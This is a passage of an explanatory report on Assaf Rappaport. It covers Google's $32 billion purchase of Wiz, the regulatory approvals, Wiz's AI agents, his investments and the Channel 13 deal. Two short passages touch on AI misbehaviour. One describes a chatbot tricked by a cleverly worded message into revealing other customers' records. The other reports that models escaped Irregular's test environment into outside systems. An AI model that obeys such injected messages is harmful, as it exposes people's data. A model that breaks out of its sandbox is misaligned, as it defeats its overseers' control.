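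The talks became regular after Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and appointed new antitrust officials. People familiar with the deal told CTech that the prospect of a friendlier review was the deciding factor. Fazal Merchant, who had joined Wiz as chief financial officer in January, played a large part in shaping the terms.

On 18 March 2025, Google announced an agreement to buy Wiz for $32 billion in cash, "subject to closing adjustments" (Google, 2025). Google said that Wiz would join Google Cloud and that Wiz's products would continue to work on the rival clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

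Google's announcement does not give the termination fee. Lev-Ram puts it at $3.5 billion, but most other reports, including Fidelity's *Alphabet to buy Wiz for $32 billion in its biggest deal* and CTech, give "more than $3.2 billion", which is probably closer. That is just over 10% of the price, so Wiz had secured better protection as well as more money.

Rappaport said he accepted because he had come to know Google's people and culture, which made saying yes "much easier" the second time. In the announcement he also mentioned Google's resources and AI expertise. This no doubt mattered, but the larger fee and the change of government had removed the main obstacles of 2024.

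The new price was 39% higher than the first offer. At 70% a year, Wiz's revenue would have grown by about 40% in the same eight months, so Google was paying roughly the same price per dollar of revenue as in its first offer. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, also attributed the higher price to Wiz's growth. Rappaport's refusal paid off mainly because the company kept growing, as he had bet it would.

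Even so, the $32 billion price was about 45 times Wiz's annual revenue. Wiz would add less than 2% to the revenue of Google's cloud business, which was over $40 billion in 2024. Luria thought that Google needed security software to compete with Microsoft for large corporate customers. Dave Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, was more skeptical and pointed to Google's "lackluster" record with acquisitions.

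### Should Wiz have gone public?

Some people in the industry thought Rappaport should have kept Wiz independent and completed the IPO. The investor Nir Polak told Lev-Ram, "They could have gone further," but added that nobody in their right mind would have decided differently in Rappaport's position. Joshua Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital invested in Wiz in 2024, said Israeli technologists had too often sold too early, but he did not include Wiz in that criticism.

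The values of other security companies support both sides. In September 2025, Palo Alto Networks, founded by the Israeli engineer Nir Zuk, had a market value of about $138 billion, so a public Wiz could in principle have become worth several times what Google offered. But Check Point, one of the oldest and best-known Israeli security companies, was worth $21.5 billion. Google had offered Wiz's founders about 50% more than that, in cash, for a five-year-old company. An IPO would have left most of their wealth in shares whose price could fall.

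### The regulators

The US Department of Justice's in-depth investigation of the deal became public in June 2025. One concern was that Google would bundle security features into its cloud and shut out competitors, according to CRN's *Google Confirms Wiz Acquisition To Close In 2026*. The department ended the investigation without imposing conditions. Bloomberg Law's *Google Clears DOJ Antitrust Hurdle for $32 Billion Wiz Deal* (2025) notes that the official record is dated 24 October, but the news came out on 4 November, when Rappaport confirmed it at a Wall Street Journal event. He called the clearance "an important milestone" and said the deal had not yet closed.

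Wiz's sales were too small for the deal to trigger an EU review automatically. The deal could have faced separate reviews in at least Cyprus, Ireland and Sweden, so Google asked the European Commission to review it instead. The Commission approved the purchase on 10 February 2026, also without conditions.

The European Commission approved Google's acquisition of Wiz in 2026 (*Commission approves Google's acquisition of Wiz*, 2026). It reasoned that Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, and that customers could switch to several credible competitors if Google bundled Wiz with its own products or stopped Wiz from working on other clouds. The Commission also examined whether Google would learn its rivals' secrets through Wiz, which connects to their clouds. It found that the data Google would get were not commercially sensitive and that other security companies could generally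 get them too.

Five campaign groups, including the Open Markets Institute and SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies corporate power, objected in *European Civil Society Organisations Condemn Clearance of Google's Acquisition of Wiz*, which SOMO published as *EU sides with Big Tech*. They argued that Wiz was valuable because it was neutral, and that Google would now have the means and motive to favour its own cloud. They also argued that smaller European cloud providers could suffer even if Amazon and Microsoft did not. They wanted the Commission to open the longer second stage of investigation that it can use in difficult cases.

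The Commission's answer is fairly strong for customers, who can leave, but weaker for small providers, because its published reasons focus on customers' alternatives and Google's largest rivals. The groups were also right that neutrality was central to Wiz. Rappaport had left Microsoft partly to build a "Switzerland" of cloud security, then sold it to one of the three big cloud companies. Google has promised to keep Wiz working on every major cloud, and it has a commercial reason to do so because many Wiz customers use Google's rivals. However, the regulators did not make the promise a condition of approval.

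Australia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye also cleared the deal unconditionally, according to *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026), a notice from Google's antitrust lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb.

### Completion

Google completed the purchase on 11 March 2026, almost a year after announcing it. Its parent company, Alphabet (2026), recorded the price in its quarterly accounts as $29.5 billion. This is $2.5 billion less than the announced price, partly because of closing adjustments and partly because it excludes payments that count as compensation for work after the sale.

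In its accounts, Alphabet valued Wiz's patents and technology at $3.6 billion and its customer relationships at $4.5 billion. Another $22.7 billion, over three-quarters of the recorded price, was goodwill, the part that accountants cannot assign to any identifiable asset. Alphabet attributed the goodwill mainly to the benefits it expected from combining the two businesses.

The sale has also led to a tax dispute over where Wiz developed its technology and where the founders were resident when they sold. Israel had collected 8.7 billion shekels from the sale by November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tax Authority demands another NIS 8 billion from Assaf Rappaport*. The Tax Authority wants another 8 billion.

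## Rappaport's work since the sale to Google

### Running Wiz inside Google

The Jerusalem Post reported in September 2026 that Rappaport had stayed on as Wiz's chief executive after the sale and that Wiz had kept its own brand within Google Cloud. Gilad also called him chief executive at the end of that month. Luttwak is still chief technology officer. Costica compared the new arrangement to being "a kid in a candy store" because it gave him rare access to Google's AI. Merav Bahat, who had joined when Wiz bought Dazz, left in June 2026, according to CTech.

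Wiz also still presents itself as independent of any one cloud. In November 2026 it advertised protection "across every cloud" on its home page, *AI Cybersecurity for All Your Cloud and AI Applications*, and said that more than 65% of the Fortune 100 used its products. Google had put the share at half when the sale closed. If both companies count customers the same way, Google's ownership hasn't driven large businesses away. The page doesn't show whether new features will reach Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as Google's, which will be a harder test.

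### Rappaport and Luttwak on AI

In May 2026, CTech and Ynet quoted Rappaport as saying that AI "creates disruption, but also opportunity" and would force companies to reinvent themselves. He said this was true of Wix, an Israeli company unrelated to Wiz that sells tools for building websites, a task AI models can now do from a written description. He also argued that Israel was falling behind in AI.

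Rappaport can easily be optimistic because Wiz can sell its products both when companies adopt AI and when attackers do. Companies that adopt it have more systems to protect, and fear of attackers who use it leads companies to buy protection.

Attackers can also target AI systems. If a company lets the customer-service chatbot on its website read the customer database, for example, an outsider may be able to get other people's records by tricking the chatbot with a cleverly worded message. Wiz's security graph includes the chatbot as another point, and Wiz searches for a path from the internet to the database much as it does for an ordinary machine. Wiz told The Jerusalem Post that it was the first company to "fully integrate native AI security" into a CNAPP. This claim is hard to check because competitors could dispute what "fully" and "native" mean.

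Luttwak has spoken more about attackers who use AI. At a conference in June 2026, he said that AI models were now better than the best humans at dealing with software vulnerabilities, and that this had happened faster than he expected (Globes, *Wiz cofounder*, 2026). He said that companies until recently had about a month to fix a critical flaw, which gave them time to test the update before installing it, but that attackers now work out how to exploit a newly disclosed flaw "within hours". He concluded that companies that don't also respond within hours will be in trouble.

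If attackers need 12 hours and the company takes 30 days, its machines are exposed for more than 29 days. Even a company that cuts its schedule to a week is exposed for six and a half days. But updating everything overnight is also risky, because an untested update can break software the business depends on. A more realistic plan is to protect the most exposed machines immediately, for instance by disconnecting them from the internet, and to test the update before installing it on the rest. The security team must know which machines are most exposed to do this, and Wiz's graph is designed to find them.

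Luttwak's warning therefore also promotes his own product. He cited statistics without naming their source, at least in Globes' account. But his argument doesn't depend on an exact number of hours, because a monthly schedule is too slow even if attackers need several days.

Rappaport expected systems to end up more secure than before, though he called the situation an arms race in which every new capability would help both sides. He said companies would have to keep switching to the newest models to find their own flaws before attackers did. He also said that access to Google's AI researchers was one reason for selling Wiz.

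Wiz now sells three AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, for this defensive work:

- The Red Agent attacks the customer's own systems to find out which flaws an intruder could really use.
- The Blue Agent investigates security alerts and judges whether each one is a real threat.
- The Green Agent works out how to fix a problem, finds the person responsible and can propose the change to the code.

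Wiz's evidence that its agents work is mainly customer praise that the company selected. Emil Vaagland, head of product security at the online marketplace company Vend, credits the Red Agent with finding critical flaws missed by both ordinary testing and Vend's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Atman Trivedi, a security director at the consulting firm ZS, says that at the end of each shift his staff check the alerts the Blue Agent has closed. This is a sensible precaution, because the staff can still catch a real break-in that the agent dismisses, though perhaps some hours late.

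### Stardust

Rappaport also invests in start-ups through Stardust, a venture capital fund he founded with Bahat, his former deputy at Microsoft. Forbes Israel's *הפורטפוליו נחשף* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the fund had raised $30 million and made more than ten investments, about half in AI and half in security. Half of the companies had not yet announced themselves. Stardust invests very early, sometimes before the founders have decided what problem to solve.

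It is unclear how much of the fund's work Rappaport does. Forbes Israel calls the fund his and Bahat's, while CTech's *Inside Assaf Rappaport's investment empire after Wiz's record-breaking exit*, published in July, describes a fund that Bahat established and Rappaport invested in. Bahat probably does most of the daily work, since she speaks for the fund in the press and Rappaport has a company to run.

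Most of the fund's investors are founders of security and AI companies, including Bahat's two partners from Dazz and the founders of Cyera and Aim Security. Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Greylock, Index Ventures, Accel and Redpoint have also invested. "Capital is plentiful today," Bahat told Forbes Israel, and she said that Stardust's real contribution was its investors' experience and contacts. She described helping founders with company structure, disagreements with one another and the terms of their next funding round.

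Her point about capital is a fair one, given the sums that the fund's companies have raised elsewhere:

| Company | What it does | Latest reported valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | AI research lab started by people from Stanford and MIT | $6 billion, October 2026 |
| Mirendil | Systems meant to speed up AI research | About $5 billion, under discussion in September 2026 |
| Engram | A learning "memory layer" for AI agents and language models | $600 million, June 2026 |
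| Irregular | Security testing and protection of advanced AI models | About $450 million, September 2025 |

Stardust has also backed Enigma, which develops AI models for robots, and the AI company Cognition.

Former Anthropic researchers founded Mirendil to build AI that speeds up AI research and development. In March 2026 it raised $200 million in its first round, at a valuation of $1 billion. Stardust could have supplied only a small part of this. If it divided its $30 million evenly among ten companies, each would get $3 million, enough to buy about 0.3% of Mirendil at that valuation. A stake of that size could be very profitable, but it would give Rappaport and Bahat little say in how Mirendil uses its technology.

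Irregular is closer to Rappaport's own field. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023, and it works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It tests how much their models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and it helps protect the models from attack. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic and Meta got out of Irregular's test environment and into other organisations' systems. Irregular blamed a configuration error, which it said it had fixed.

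### His private investments

Rappaport was an active investor long before Stardust. In July 2026, CTech counted at least 37 start-ups in his portfolio, along with eight venture capital funds, including Sequoia and Gili Raanan's Cyberstarts. He usually invests no more than several hundred thousand dollars and stays out of management. Founders and venture firms bring him most of the opportunities, because his name helps them attract other investors and customers. He made ten of these investments in the first half of 2026, in businesses ranging from identity security to autonomous defence systems.

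One of his best-known holdings is Anthropic, which competes with his employer in AI, although Google has itself invested in Anthropic.

Eleven of the companies Rappaport has invested in have been bought or had another kind of exit. The largest exit was SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere, which makes the AI coding assistant Cursor, for about $60 billion in shares. ServiceNow bought another, Armis, for about $7.75 billion. Yevgeny Dibrov, Adallom's former head of sales, co-founded Armis, and he and Rappaport had each invested $100,000 in the other's start-up.

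The list also includes Dazz, so Rappaport had a personal stake in a company that Wiz bought under his leadership. This was a conflict of interest, although if he invested his usual amount, he stood to gain far less from the purchase than from Wiz's own success.

The four founders have set up a family office, a private firm that manages wealthy people's money, to invest part of what Google paid them. They don't yet know how much they will keep, because the tax dispute over the sale is unresolved. According to The Jerusalem Post, they have offered the Tax Authority much less than it wants, and the two sides were negotiating in late November 2026.

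### Channel 13

The founders' most contentious purchase is Channel 13, one of Israel's main commercial channels. Rappaport's group of technology entrepreneurs began bidding for it in January 2026 and said it wanted an independent, apolitical news channel. The owner, Len Blavatnik's Access Industries, had first agreed to sell to Patrick Drahi, who owns the cable company Hot and the broadcaster i24 News. Drahi's bid ran into trouble with the Second Authority, which regulates commercial television, and Rappaport's group overtook him.

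The group reached an agreement in March. According to Globes' *Tech group buying Reshet 13 as Drahi hits regulatory snags*, the group would pay $25 million for a majority stake, which later reports put at 74%, and invest another $100 million over three years. CTech puts the investment at $120 million, which may include most of the purchase price. The group hopes the channel will cover its operating costs by the end of the third year.

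The buyer is formally the Merit Spread Foundation, a non-profit organisation. Its donors own no shares in the channel, which is meant to protect the journalists from them. The original group also included the president of Wix and the founder of Riskified, which sells fraud-prevention software. CTech's *Wiz founders Rappaport and Costica to finance Reshet 13 acquisition alone* reported in August that neither of them had paid in, leaving Rappaport and Costica to cover the whole cost.

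This weakens the protection. With many donors, the channel could risk offending one, but now it depends on two men who are close business partners. Ynet also reported that Rappaport and his people were already involved in running the channel and in decisions about content before the regulator had approved the sale. This shows that the foundation had not kept them out of the channel's operations, but not that they interfered with reporting, since "content" can mean entertainment programmes as well as news.

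The regulator approved the transfer on 16 September 2026. The conditions of the approval included transparency rules and controls to prevent improper influence on programmes, according to Globes. IsraelInfo's *Второе управление разрешило продать 13 канал фонду Раппопорта* reports that the communications minister, Shlomo Karhi, called the decision illegal.

Karhi's objection followed a dispute over the regulator's council. In June the Supreme Court had reinstated the previous council, even though it had fewer members than the law requires. The government replied in July that it would not recognise any decision the council made while it was below that minimum. The September approval allowed the buyers to take control, but it did not end this dispute or itself complete the transfer of shares.

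Ten days later, Rappaport appeared on Roni Kuban's interview programme on Israeli public television. He spoke about the Google deal, his wealth and his growing public role, and explained the purchase of Channel 13 by saying that "the free media is under attack". The government's refusal to recognise the regulator gives this claim some support, although the missing council members also gave the government a legal argument. Walla's television critic thought the interview looked perfect but came away slightly uneasy.

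Critics of the purchase doubt that the channel will be apolitical. Several spoke to the news agency JNS for *Israeli left ecstatic as high-tech group acquires ‘Channel 13,’ but impact doubtful*. One, Mordechai, warned against falling "prey to their ideas". Another, Amiur, compared Rappaport to Sheldon Adelson, the American casino owner who founded the newspaper Israel Hayom. Amiur said that a man who buys a media outlet to influence public debate, knowing he will lose money, deserves respect.

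The comparison is a mixed compliment, because Israel Hayom was known for supporting Netanyahu. But Amiur is probably right about the money. Even if the channel stops losing money after three years, the founders will by then have spent more than $100 million that it may never earn back. They call the spending an "impact investment", made for its public benefit as well as any profit, and say its purpose is to secure the channel's editorial independence. The foundation would not answer JNS's questions about the direction it planned for the channel.

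### Israel Bidur and other deals

In July 2026 the foundation bought 60% of Z Platform, the parent company of Israel Bidur, which publishes entertainment news and gossip on social media. Globes' *Assaf Rappaport buys Israeli social media group* (2026) reports that the deal valued Z Platform at 80 million shekels, so the stake was worth 48 million, or about $16 million. The buyers can later acquire another 25%.

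Israel Bidur has 1.7 million followers on Instagram and about 1.1 million on TikTok, so the founders gained a way to reach people who may not watch television news. The brothers David and Shlomo Saar, who founded Israel Bidur, still manage it separately from Channel 13, but the two businesses share a chief executive, Idan Elrom.

The Wiz founders have also tried to buy businesses outside technology and the media. In July Rappaport was in early talks about a 25% stake in Herzliya Medical Center, a private hospital. CTech reported in September that Clalit, an Israeli health fund, had blocked the founders' bid by using its right to buy a shareholder's 10% stake first.

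In October all four founders were in the final stages of negotiating for the McDonald's franchise in Israel, but had not signed an agreement. As of 21 October they were also in the early stages of considering a bid for CAL, a credit card company, after Discount Bank's earlier deal to sell it collapsed.
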